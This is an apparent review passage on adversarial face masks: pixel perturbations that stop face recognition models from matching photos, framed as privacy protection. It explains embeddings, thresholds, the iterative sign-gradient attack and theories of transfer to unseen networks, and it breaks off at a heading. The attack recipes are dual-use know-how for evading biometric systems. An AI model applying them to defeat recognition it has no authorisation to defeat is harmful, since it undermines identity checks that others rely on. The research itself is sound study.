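# Transferability of Adversarial Face Masks to Unseen Face Recognition Models

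## How face recognition works and what a mask has to do

An adversarial face mask is a small change to the pixels of a face photo, meant to stop face recognition software from matching the photo to the person in it. The photo looks the same or almost the same to a human viewer. People who post photos online may want such masks because anyone can collect public photos and search them for faces without asking. The idea comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network get them wrong.

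The person adding the mask rarely knows which network will process the photo later. They compute the mask on a network they can run themselves, the surrogate model, and hope that it also fools the network somebody else runs, the target model. When it does, the mask transfers. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has the target model's parameters and black-box if not, and for photos on the open internet the black-box case is the realistic one. (Cloth masks over the nose and mouth are a separate matter. The term "worn mask" keeps them apart.)

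### From photo to decision

*CosFace* (Wang, Wang et al., 2018) divides face recognition into detection, feature extraction and classification. In practice, there is also an alignment step after detection, in which software crops and positions the face so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly the same place every time. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo et al., 2018) used five facial points to produce crops of 112 by 112 pixels. A convolutional network then turned each crop into 512 numbers, called an embedding, which took the smaller of the paper's two networks 8.9 milliseconds. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but embeddings of the same person lie close together and embeddings of different people lie far apart.

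Before comparing two embeddings, the system scales each to length one, so that only direction counts. The cosine similarity of embeddings a and b is then their dot product, a·b = cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Many papers report a distance instead, and for vectors of length one the two carry the same information:

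‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 a·b = 2 − 2 cos θ

Squared distance runs from 0 to 4. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) shows a few photo pairs with difficult lighting and pose. A squared-distance cut-off of 1.1, equivalent to a cosine of 0.45, correctly separates the pairs of the same person from the pairs of different people. Some papers use plain distance instead, and a cut-off of 1.1 in those papers equals a squared distance of 1.21.

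The threshold is the largest distance at which the system still accepts two photos as the same person. It varies considerably between networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, reports best squared-distance thresholds for 15 networks that range from 1.083 to 1.683, equivalent to angles of about 63 to 81 degrees. Two embeddings 70 degrees apart would count as different people under the lowest threshold and as the same person under the highest.

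Operators usually choose a threshold by its false acceptance rate (FAR), the share of different-person pairs that the system wrongly accepts because their distance is at or below the threshold. Lowering the threshold cuts false acceptances but rejects more genuine matches. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (Zhong and Deng, 2020) sets each network's threshold at a FAR of 0.001, using 6,000 photo pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set. Only 3,000 of those pairs show different people, according to *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), so the threshold rests on just three wrong acceptances. Schroff and colleagues computed their rates on far more data, 100,000 by 100,000 image pairs.

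Systems use this comparison for verification or identification. Verification (1:1) checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification (1:N) takes a photo of an unknown person, the probe, and looks for the same person in a gallery of stored, labelled photos. The simplest version ranks the gallery by distance to the probe and returns the nearest photo. This ranking needs no threshold, so it always produces a top match, even for someone who isn't in the gallery. Miller, Brossard and colleagues (2015), in *MegaFace*, collected a million faces from the photo site Flickr and found that identification rates fell as they added more of these distractors to the gallery.

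### Training with a classifier, then removing it

Most of these networks learn their embeddings by solving a different problem from the one they later face. During training the network has one extra layer, which holds a weight vector W_j for each person j in the training data. Its task is to name the right person out of thousands. For a photo of person y with embedding x (not yet scaled to length one), the softmax function turns the layer's scores into a probability:

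p(y) = exp(W_y·x + b_y) / Σ_j exp(W_j·x + b_j)

Here b_j is a constant that the network learns for each person. The softmax loss is −log p(y), averaged over the photos, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce this loss. With 512 weights for each of the 85,000 people in Deng and colleagues' largest in-house training set, the extra layer has about 43.5 million weights. After training, they discarded this layer and kept only the part that produces embeddings, which is called a feature extractor.

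Discarding the layer makes sense because it can identify only people in the training data, and the people to be recognized are usually not among them. *SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) uses this distinction to define closed-set and open-set recognition. In a closed-set system, every person to be recognized is a class in the training data, so recognition is ordinary classification. In an open-set system, those people are absent from the training data, so the system has to compare embeddings. It then identifies a person by verifying the probe against each person in the gallery.

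Closed-set and open-set systems differ in the people and data involved, but their networks can be much the same. In *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing face recognition under attack, Tong, Chen and colleagues turned open-set systems into closed-set ones by adding a final layer with 100 outputs to existing feature extractors and training each on 150 photos of each of 100 people. Most open-set extractors, in turn, began as classifiers. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) notes that training only requires the classes to be separable, whereas open-set use requires wide gaps between people who were not in the training data. Schroff and colleagues wrote that "one has to hope" a classifier's inner layer works on new faces.

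Much of the work on loss functions since then has tried to close that gap. Schroff and colleagues' triplet loss drops the classification layer and compares three photos: an anchor, another photo of the same person and a photo of someone else. It penalizes the network unless the stranger's photo is farther from the anchor than the matching photo is, by a margin of 0.2 in squared distance. CosFace and ArcFace keep the classification layer but scale embeddings and weight vectors to length one, so that each class's score depends only on the angle θ between the embedding and that class's weight vector. Both then make the right answer harder to reach by using a margin m to lower the true person's score. CosFace subtracts the margin from the score, giving cos θ − m, while ArcFace adds it to the angle, giving cos(θ + m).

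For example, suppose a photo's embedding lies 60 degrees from its own class vector. Without a margin, its score is 0.50. With the settings that Deng and colleagues found best, the score drops to 0.15 under CosFace (m = 0.35) and to 0.02 under ArcFace (m = 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees). To reduce the loss, the network has to pull the embeddings of each person's photos into a tighter cluster.

Three public databases supplied the training data for many of the networks in the transfer experiments:

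| Database | People | Photos | Photos per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | 10,575 | 494,414 | about 47 |
| VGGFace2 (2017) | 9,131 | 3.31 million | about 363 |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | about 100,000 | about 10 million | about 100 |

Yi, Lei and colleagues (*Learning Face Representation from Scratch*, 2014) built CASIA-WebFace from the film site IMDb, and Cao, Shen and colleagues (*VGGFace2*, 2017) downloaded their images from Google Image Search. Researchers mostly use cleaned versions of MS-Celeb-1M, because the original has many wrong labels. All three datasets rely heavily on celebrities, so a famous person in an open-set test may already be in the training data. To avoid this, Yi and colleagues removed 1,043 people whose names also appeared in LFW, and Deng and colleagues also removed overlapping people.

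### Computing a mask

The task of a mask is to move a photo's embedding. Take a photo x, a second photo r of the same person and a surrogate network f. A mask δ for dodging, which means not being recognized as oneself, is the solution of a constrained problem:

maximize ‖f(x + δ) − f(r)‖² subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets each value change by up to about 3% of that range. For impersonation, which means being recognized as a specific other person, r is a photo of that person and the distance has to shrink instead of grow.

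This is a feature-level attack, because it works on the embedding. An attack on a closed-set system can instead work at the label level, by lowering the probability of the correct class or raising the probability of a chosen one. Tong and colleagues use label-level attacks on closed-set systems and feature-level attacks on open-set ones. A label-level attack on an open-set extractor is possible but awkward, since the protected person has no label. Zhong and Deng did it by restoring the classification layer and using whatever training identity the network assigned to the photo as the label.

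There is no formula for the best δ, so people approach it in small steps. The standard recipe is the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, which researchers later adapted to embeddings. One step at ε = 8 goes as follows. The user runs the current version of the photo through the surrogate and measures the distance between its embedding and that of r. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, then gives the gradient, meaning how much the distance would change with each pixel value. A 112 by 112 colour crop has 37,632 such values. The user throws away the sizes and keeps only the signs. Where the sign is positive the value goes up by 1, and where it is negative the value goes down by 1. Finally a clipping rule returns any value that has strayed too far from the original:

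new value = min(255, original + ε, max(0, original − ε, proposed value))

With ε = 8, a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If its gradient stays positive, it reaches 128 on the eighth step and stays there. A value of 250 can rise only to 255, the maximum. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is 10 for ε = 8. They chose this rule by trial so that pixels could change by the full ε without unnecessary computation.

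Keeping only the sign of the gradient is the right choice under this kind of limit because the limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a version that makes the full change in one step. The paper also explains how such a small change can have a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect because its contributions mostly cancel.

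The mask's starting values matter too. If the user has only one photo and tries to push its embedding away from the original, the distance starts at zero and there is no useful gradient to follow. *OPOM* (Zhong and Deng, 2022), which makes one mask for all photos of a person, starts instead from random values between −ε and ε. With ε = 8, it takes 16 steps, just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

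The calculation so far uses only the surrogate model. A mask that moves the surrogate's embedding past any threshold may barely move the target model's.

### Kinds of mask

Masks differ first in how many photos they have to work on. An image-specific mask fits one photo, so the user has to compute a new one for each photo. The user computes a person-specific mask once and adds it to every photo of the same person, including photos not yet taken. A universal mask has to work across different people. Each type is more constrained than the one before, because a single pattern has to work across more variation in pose, lighting and identity.

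It also matters which photos are masked. Zhong and Deng mask the probes and leave the gallery clean, because a recognition service may already hold the user's old photos. The tool LowKey masks the gallery photos instead, so that a clean probe finds no match. Fawkes, another tool, alters photos that a system will later train on, a form of data poisoning that depends on that training taking place. Results for one arrangement do not apply to the others. For example, someone with ten years of clean photos online cannot rely on gallery masks, because a clean probe can still match the old photos.

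Other attacks change objects that a person wears. Tong and colleagues tested patterned eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and coloured grids on worn masks. The optimization is much the same, except that the change stays inside a fixed region and may take any colour there. A sticker can change about a fifth of the image by any amount, whereas their pixel masks covered the whole image at ε = 8 and changed each value only slightly. Transfer rates for eyeglasses are therefore weak evidence of transfer rates for pixel masks.

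### Counting successes

Papers on masks report success as a percentage, but the percentages answer different questions.

| Measure | A masked photo counts as a success if | The rate also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging success rate | its distance to a clean photo of the same person exceeds the threshold | the threshold |
| Hit rate | its distance to a photo of the chosen other person is below the threshold | the threshold and the choice of pairs |
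| Protection success rate | the right person is not the top match (Top-1), or not among the five best (Top-5) | the size and make-up of the gallery |

A stricter system, with a lower FAR, makes dodging easier and impersonation harder for the same masks, because it accepts fewer pairs of every kind. Even at a fixed threshold, the two goals are not equally difficult. A dodging mask can move the embedding in any direction that takes it far enough from the wearer's own, whereas an impersonation mask has to bring it close to the target's. Yang and colleagues describe impersonation as generally harder, so a 30% impersonation hit rate could come from a stronger attack than a 60% dodging rate.

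Protection success rates are based on a ranking, which has no threshold, so they can disagree with verification results. Suppose a system accepts pairs up to a squared distance of 1.4, and a mask moves a probe to 1.5 from the person's gallery photo. The mask has worked in verification. But if every other face in the gallery is farther than 1.5 from the probe, the person is still the top match, and the mask has failed by Top-1. If the mask instead moves the probe only to 1.2, and a stranger's gallery photo is at 1.1, the mask has failed in verification but succeeded by Top-1. This second outcome is more likely when the gallery contains more strangers, so a protection success rate means little without the gallery size.

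Success rates from different studies can measure different tasks, even when the same researchers report them. Zhong and Deng's 2020 hit rates came from 10,000 pairs, made by matching 100 source photos with 100 target photos of other people. Their 2022 protection success rates came from searches. For one of the two test sets, they took five photos each of 500 people, placed each photo in turn in a gallery with 10,000 distractors, and used the person's other four photos as masked probes, which also made 10,000 tests. Rates also vary within the same experiment because Top-5 is a stricter test than Top-1. One set of their masks scored 78.0% by Top-1 and 69.4% by Top-5 against the same target network.

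Tong and colleagues report an "attack success rate" for both closed-set and open-set systems, but success means something different for each. An attack on their closed-set systems succeeds when the system gives the wrong answer among 100 known people. A dodging attack on their open-set systems succeeds when a pair of photos falls on the wrong side of a threshold set at a FAR of 0.001. A gap between the two rates can therefore come from the scoring as well as from the networks. They define the rate as one minus accuracy, so it also includes any photos that the system would have got wrong without a mask. Zhong and Deng guarded against this by requiring test photos that the networks recognized almost every time when unmasked.

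## Theory: why masks transfer, and why the open-set setting might make it harder

An attacker computes a mask from the gradient of one particular network, the surrogate. The mask can work on another network only if that network reacts to the same pixel changes in a similar way. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several competing explanations for why separately trained networks might do so, including similar decision boundaries, similar gradients and simple surrogates. Most of this theory comes from work on object classifiers, so applying it to faces requires some care.

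### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from a linear approximation. Let g be the gradient of the target model's loss with respect to the pixels. A small mask δ then raises that loss by about δ·g. The user doesn't know g and has to use the surrogate's gradient ĝ instead. If the budget limits the Euclidean length of the mask to ε, the best mask for the surrogate is ε ĝ/‖ĝ‖, and its effect on the target is

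Δℓ ≈ ε (ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. A user with full access to the target would make φ zero and get the white-box maximum, ε‖g‖. So cos φ, the gradient alignment, is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer. The length ‖g‖ measures how sensitive the target is to its input, and no choice of surrogate can change it.

Face masks usually have a limit on each pixel value, and the measure then changes slightly. The best mask for the surrogate becomes ε sign(ĝ), and the fraction that survives is

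Σ sign(ĝ_i) g_i / Σ |g_i|

The fraction of the white-box effect that survives is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient where the two signs agree, minus the sum where they disagree, divided by the total. If the signs agree on pixels that hold 60% of the total, 20% of the effect survives. If the signs were random, almost none would. The calculation doesn't need a class label, so it works just as well when the loss is the distance between two embeddings.

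Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the stability of the surrogate. If retraining the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data changes its loss on the masked photo a lot, the mask was probably exploiting a quirk of one training run. Flexible models vary more in this way, so simpler surrogates should produce masks that transfer better.

They tested these predictions on images of handwritten eights and nines, with separate sets of 5,900 images for targets and surrogates. For each type of model, they compared a flexible version with one strongly regularized to learn a smoother function. Attacks built on the smoother surrogates transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Gradient alignment also predicted how close each transferred attack came to the white-box error rate. Tests on Android malware gave similar results. On face photos,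 though, Demontis and colleagues tested only poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, so their study gives no direct evidence about masks on probes.

Gradient alignment is also limited in practice because computing it requires the target's gradient, which a black-box user lacks. The linear approximation is reliable only for small changes. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) starts from a more careful upper bound on transfer, which rises with gradient similarity and also depends on the size of the gradients and the smoothness of the networks, but this bound also applies only below a certain perturbation budget. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that the cosine counts every pixel as active, although networks hardened against attacks effectively ignore many of them.

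### Shared features

Gradient alignment is a condition for transfer. It doesn't explain why two networks would meet that condition. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the reason in the training data. They define a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

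E[y·h(x)] > 0

A useful feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change to each image:

E[min over δ of y·h(x + δ)] > 0

Useful features that fail this second test are non-robust. They are real patterns that help with ordinary photos, but a change too small for people to notice can reverse them. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a mask that reverses those features should fool both.

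The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. For each training photo, Ilyas and colleagues picked a target class, added a small change that made an existing network see that class, and relabelled the photo to match. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. They then trained a new network on it and tested it on ordinary photos with correct labels. When they had picked the target classes at random, the new network got 63.3% right. In a second version, they gave all photos of a class the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would get the test photos wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. Normal training gives 95.3% and guessing gives 10%, so the small changes must have contained real information about the classes.

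To connect this to transfer, they trained five architectures on the second dataset, using changes made on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Architectures that learned more from these changes were also fooled more often by attacks made on a ResNet-50. The theory predicts this pattern, though five architectures is a small sample.

Not every successful attack uses shared features. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that neither transfer nor teach a new network the classes. This supports their explanation of transfer, but it also means that a mask can defeat the surrogate completely without changing any feature the target uses. The shared features also may not be mainly non-robust. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks transfer better from classifiers trained to resist attacks, and suggests that robust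 features are more universal than non-robust ones.

All of these experiments used object classifiers, and the source and target usually had the same classes. Two face networks may have few training identities in common, so the theory would apply to them only if they shared features that distinguish people in general.

### Nearly matching embeddings

There is good evidence that face networks do learn similar things. McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021), in *Canonical Face Embeddings*, took ten publicly available networks, which between them covered five training datasets, five architectures and several loss functions. For each pair they ran 11,856 photos through both networks and fitted a matrix M to convert one network's embeddings into the other's:

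f_B(x) ≈ M f_A(x)

They then compared converted embeddings from network A with network B's own embeddings, using a separate set of photos of people who were not in the networks' training data. At a FAR of 0.01, the networks on their own accepted an average of 96% of genuine matches, compared with 95% for the converted embeddings. The average was 91% when M could only rotate the embeddings, not stretch them.

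The figure for rotations matters most for masks because a rotation Q preserves angles, with (Qa)·(Qb) = a·b for any two embeddings a and b. If the target's embedding of every image were a rotated copy of the surrogate's, the two networks would give the same cosine for every pair of photos, masked or unmasked, and transfer would be perfect. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for networks with a single output. If two such networks compute the same function through linearly related internal representations, any change to the input harms both equally. A general linear map gives a weaker guarantee for face recognition, because it can stretch some directions more than others and so change the cosines.

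Real networks match only approximately, so the relation is f_B(x) = Q f_A(x) + e(x), where the error e(x) is small for ordinary photos. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted their maps on ordinary photos, so the error could be much larger for masked ones. Masks also depend on the functions' slopes, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. For example, 0.01·sin(1000t) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Similar embedding spaces therefore make transfer more likely, but they don't determine how much to expect.

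Some pairs of networks also matched badly. A ResNet-100 that used a random 10% of the identities in its loss calculations was accurate on its own, but its embeddings converted poorly to those of three smaller or weaker networks. A mask user can't know in advance whether an unknown target will be a poor match like this.

These results are still evidence against the idea that open-set networks have unrelated embeddings. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, found linear maps between closed-set object classifiers as well as between open-set face networks. The maps between classifiers with the same classes are less surprising, since training pushes them all toward the same labels. Face networks trained on different identities don't share labels, but their embeddings still nearly match after a linear map.

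### The open-set argument: no class and few photos

The common claim that open-set extractors are harder to attack combines several independent arguments, only some of which concern the target model. The protected person has no class in the model, so the user has to represent that person from a few photos. The surrogate and target were trained on different people. The mask has to push the embedding past a threshold, and face networks may rely on different parts of the face.

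*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng et al., 2018) explains the missing-class problem using the classifier's last layer. An attack that lowers the top class's score pushes the embedding f in the direction −W_max, away from that class's weight vector. If the person in the photo wasn't in the training data, W_max belongs to whichever other person scores highest, and pushing the embedding away from them is a poor substitute for pushing it away from the person in the photo.

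Their solution is to ignore the classes and push the embedding toward its opposite, −f. If this worked completely, a gallery photo with a cosine of 0.70 to the original would have a cosine of −0.70 to the masked version. They tested it on searches for pedestrians in camera images, with different people in the training and test sets. Without an attack, the top match was correct 88.56% of the time. In white-box tests at ε = 8, a label-level iterative attack reduced this to 28.12%, even though its labels belonged to the wrong people, and the feature-level attack reduced it to 11.02%.

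The feature-level attack also transferred. At ε = 16, image changes computed on a ResNet-50 cut the rate of correct top matches on a DenseNet-121, a different architecture, from 89.96% to 10.24%. Zheng and colleagues worked with whole bodies rather than faces, and both networks apparently learned from the same training set, so this is a fairly easy case for transfer. Still, the system was open-set, and having no class for each test person gave it little protection.

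The missing class is a problem with the surrogate, so it can arise whether the target is open-set or closed-set. Suppose a company trains a closed-set classifier on its own 500 employees, and one of them makes a mask at home using a public face network. The target has a class for this employee but the surrogate doesn't, so a label-level attack faces the same difficulty as it would against an open-set target. A feature-level attack avoids the difficulty in both cases.

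The shortage of photos poses a similar problem. Zhong and Deng point out in their 2022 paper that without a class for the protected person, the user has to infer the identity from whatever photos that person provides. A class's weight vector W_y would already summarize many photos.

A little geometry shows what can go wrong with a single reference photo. Let its embedding be r, and suppose it has a cosine of 0.70 with the unknown gallery photo. The gallery embedding is then 0.70r + 0.71u, where u has length one and is at a right angle to r. For a masked photo with embedding m, the cosine with the gallery photo is

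0.70 (m·r) + 0.71 (m·u)

The user's objective reduces only the first term. The second term reflects whatever the masked photo and the gallery photo share that the reference photo lacks, such as a similar pose. If m·r is −0.10 and m·u is 0.40, the gallery cosine is still about 0.21. Using more reference photos reduces this problem, and so does modelling the identity from them more accurately, as Zhong and Deng do. Both improve the user's objective without changing the target's robustness.

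### Training on different people

Differences in training data are a more serious reason to expect difficult transfer, because they affect how the target behaves. If the two networks were trained on images of different people, they may rely on different features, and their gradients may align less. Zhong and Deng (2020) also cited the variety of loss functions and architectures in face recognition as a reason to expect difficulty.

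Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* that most transfer experiments train the source and target models on the same dataset, which probably makes the results too optimistic. In a comparison of closed-set and open-set systems, a high closed-set transfer rate may therefore come from shared training data and have little to do with closed-set recognition itself.

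One study removed the overlap between the surrogates' classes and the targets' classes. It grouped ImageNet photos into 30 broad classes and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to the targets. In the harder of two splits, the surrogates had all the dogs and the targets had all the cats and vehicles. The attack aimed to make the target report a specific class that the surrogates had never seen. To find a stand-in for that class, the study ran photos from the surrogates' classes through the target and recorded which ones it assigned to the desired class. The attack then pushed the test photo toward the stand-in class on the surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 16, it could reliably reach a variety of the target's classes in both splits.

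So disjoint training classes don't rule out transfer, even for the harder task of producing one specific wrong answer. The method needs some queries to the target, which a person posting photos online usually can't make. But two groups of faces have far more in common than dogs and vehicles do. The nearly matching face embeddings suggest the same thing, since several of those networks were trained on different databases. Training on different people probably reduces transfer somewhat, but neither result measures the reduction.

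The people used to train different research networks often overlap, since two celebrity databases may well include some of the same people. A commercial service trained on private data could differ more from any public surrogate than the public networks differ from each other.

Closed-set transfer can also be difficult. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made attacks on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16 and tested them on other object classifiers. The basic iterative attack fooled the ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, but fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, 36.5% of the time and ViT, a vision transformer, only 7.5%. Differences in architecture can evidently block most transfer even in a closed-set test. If a mask fails to transfer between two face networks with different architectures, the open-set setting is only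 one possible reason.

### A threshold instead of the nearest boundary

In a closed-set system, a mask only has to get the photo across the nearest class boundary, while in open-set verification it has to push the embedding past a set distance. The open-set task may be harder, depending on how that distance compares with the distance to the nearest class boundary.

Take an illustrative case with invented figures. An unmasked photo has a cosine of 0.70 with the person's gallery photo, and the target accepts pairs with a cosine of at least 0.30. The mask lowers the surrogate's cosine by 0.80. If 60% of this shift carries over, the target's cosine falls by 0.48 to 0.22, and the mask hides the person. If only 40% carries over, the cosine falls by 0.32 to 0.38, and the system still recognizes the person. For a starting cosine s, a threshold τ and a surrogate shift Δ, the share that has to carry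 over is

(s − τ) / Δ

which is 50% in this example. For the thresholds of Yang and colleagues' 15 networks, equivalent to cosines from 0.16 to 0.46, the share would range from 68% down to 30%.

A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the drop needed to change its answer depends on the runner-up's score rather than a fixed threshold. If the right class scores 0.70 and the runner-up scores 0.62, a drop of just over 0.08 is enough. If the runner-up scores only 0.15, the drop has to exceed 0.55, which is more than the verification system requires. Margin losses such as CosFace and ArcFace are designed to widen this gap for people in the training data, so a confident classifier could be harder to attack than an open-set system.

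In a 1:N search, the mask has to push the wearer's score below that of the closest stranger in the gallery. The table continues the invented example and assumes that the mask doesn't change the strangers' scores.

| System | Score the mask has to get below | Share of the shift that has to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with a threshold of 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Classifier with a close runner-up | 0.62 | 10% |
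| Classifier with a distant runner-up | 0.15 | 69% |
| Search with a close stranger in the gallery | 0.42 | 35% |
| Search with no close stranger in the gallery | 0.20 | 63% |

Gallery size determines which kind of search is more likely. Suppose the threshold of 0.30 gives a FAR of 0.001. In a gallery of 10,000 strangers, a probe will have, on average, about ten strangers scoring 0.30 or higher. The closest one is usually above the threshold, so defeating the search takes a smaller shift than defeating verification. In a gallery of 100 strangers, the expected number is 0.1, and the search is usually the harder one to defeat. This assumes that a masked photo resembles strangers about as often as an ordinary photo does. If the gallery holds several photos of the protected person, the mask also has to lower the score of the best match among them.

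The threshold is easy to cross on a network the user can run. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest change that iterative white-box dodging needed on each of their networks. The medians ranged from 1.06 to 1.78 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, far below the usual budget of 8. An attack can use the rest of the budget to push the embedding well past the surrogate's threshold, so it may still work if it loses some of its effect in transfer. Demontis and colleagues likewise recommend using the full budget against classifiers instead of stopping just past the boundary.

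However, the extra budget doesn't lower the cosine in proportion. In the example, a drop of 0.40 is enough to reach the threshold. If a change of 1.78 produced that drop and the response stayed linear, a change of 8 would lower the cosine by about 1.8, from 0.70 to −1.1, which is impossible because a cosine can't go below −1. The linear formula therefore shows the direction of the effect but becomes unreliable at the budgets people use.

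### Attention to different parts of the face

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation specific to faces. They mapped the image regions that most influence a network's output and found that these regions differ between face networks, even for the same photo. The regions are generally more similar across object classifiers. A mask concentrated on the region that most influences the surrogate might therefore miss the region that the target uses.

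The evidence for this is fairly thin. Yang and colleagues show example maps, but they don't measure how much the maps overlap or test whether masks transfer better between networks with more overlap. They also note that the areas around the eyes and nose are prominent overall, so the maps do overlap somewhat. The maps show where a network is sensitive, but not the direction in which to change each pixel, which matters most for a mask. Two networks could both be sensitive around the eyes and still have gradients with opposite signs there.

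Their landmark-guided cutout, which hides patches around facial landmarks while computing the mask, did improve transfer. This fits the explanation, but hiding parts of the image could also help by keeping the mask from overfitting to the surrogate. A cleaner test would measure how much the maps overlap for many pairs of networks and compare that with each pair's transfer rate.

Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't really concern open-set recognition. Adding a classification layer would turn each of these extractors into a closed-set system, but if the layers below it stayed the same, a mask would shift the embeddings by the same amount.

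### What only measurement can settle

Theory lets the user distinguish weaknesses in their objective from robustness in the target and calculate how large a shift each decision rule requires, but not predict how much of the surrogate's shift will transfer to an unseen network. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a bound on how well an attack works on unseen targets. Part of the bound depends on the attack's success on the surrogates and on how stable that success is under small changes to the image, both of which the user can measure. Another part is the discrepancy between surrogates and targets, which the user can't measure without access to the targets.

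The share of the shift that carries over may vary even for a given pair of networks. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) studied six image encoders whose embeddings can be compared with text embeddings. They altered images to match a text target on one encoder, then used independent models to judge whether the altered images showed more of that target. For encoders trained to resist attacks, larger shifts were associated with stronger evidence of the target from the independent models, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51. For CLIP, a widely used standard encoder, the correlation was consistent with zero. These were not face networks, and matching a chosen target is closer to impersonation than to dodging. Still, a large shift on the surrogate is not enough to predict the shift on the target, so the fixed percentages in the threshold example are a simplification.

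To isolate the effect of open-set recognition, an experiment would have to keep the feature extractor, photos and masks the same and change only the decision rule. It would also have to match the two systems' error rates on unmasked photos, since a lenient threshold or a narrow gap between classes could produce a difference by itself. A comparison that also changes the training data, the architecture or the attack objective can show which system is harder to fool, but not whether the open-set setting caused the difference.

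## Experiments that compare closed-set and open-set systems

*FACESEC*, by Tong and colleagues, is the most direct comparison on faces. Its abstract calls open-set systems "more vulnerable than closed-set systems under different types of attacks", which contradicts the common claim that open-set extractors are harder to attack. The results support the abstract for patterns on glasses, stickers and worn masks. For faint changes to the whole photo, the kind a privacy mask makes, the main results suggest that open-set systems are less vulnerable.

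### Setup and main results

Tong and colleagues tested five networks: VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace networks of different depths. In the open-set tests, the networks verified 100 frontal photos from LFW, one per person, against a gallery that held another photo of each person. The system recognized a probe if its cosine similarity to the same person's gallery photo was above the threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.001.

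For the closed-set tests, each network was turned into a classifier of 100 people from VGGFace2, with one photo per person kept for testing. Both kinds of system were therefore tested on 100 photos. The paper doesn't mention freezing the original layers during the 60 epochs of training, so the closed-set extractors probably differ somewhat from the original open-set networks.

In the zero-knowledge condition, the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. The attacker computes each change on an ensemble of the other four architectures and then tries it on the target, with ε = 8 for whole-image changes.

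The paper gives open-set results for this condition on only two targets. The table compares them with the closed-set results for dodging. Its last column gives the difference in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Target | Change | Closed-set | Open-set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Whole image | 40% | 26% | −14 (−27 to −1) |
| VGGFace | Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | +56 (+45 to +67) |
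| VGGFace | Stickers | 5% | 56% | +51 (+40 to +62) |
| VGGFace | Worn mask | 26% | 67% | +41 (+28 to +54) |
| FaceNet | Whole image | 83% | 55% | −28 (−40 to −16) |
| FaceNet | Eyeglass frames | 13% | 54% | +41 (+29 to +53) |
| FaceNet | Stickers | 1% | 13% | +12 (+5 to +19) |
| FaceNet | Worn mask | 30% | 62% | +32 (+19 to +45) |

The intervals use the standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on 100 photos:

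√(p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100)

For whole-image changes on VGGFace, the standard error is 6.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval around the 14-point drop runs from about −27 to −1. It only just excludes zero, which could easily happen by chance in one of eight comparisons. The drop on FaceNet and the six increases are too large to explain this way. But the formula accounts only for random variation in which photos were chosen. Other surrogates or a different set of 100 people could change the rates further.

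Which type of system is harder to fool depends on the kind of change made to the image. The open-set systems were harder to fool in the two whole-image rows, which are the ones that matter for privacy masks.

### Single surrogates and impersonation

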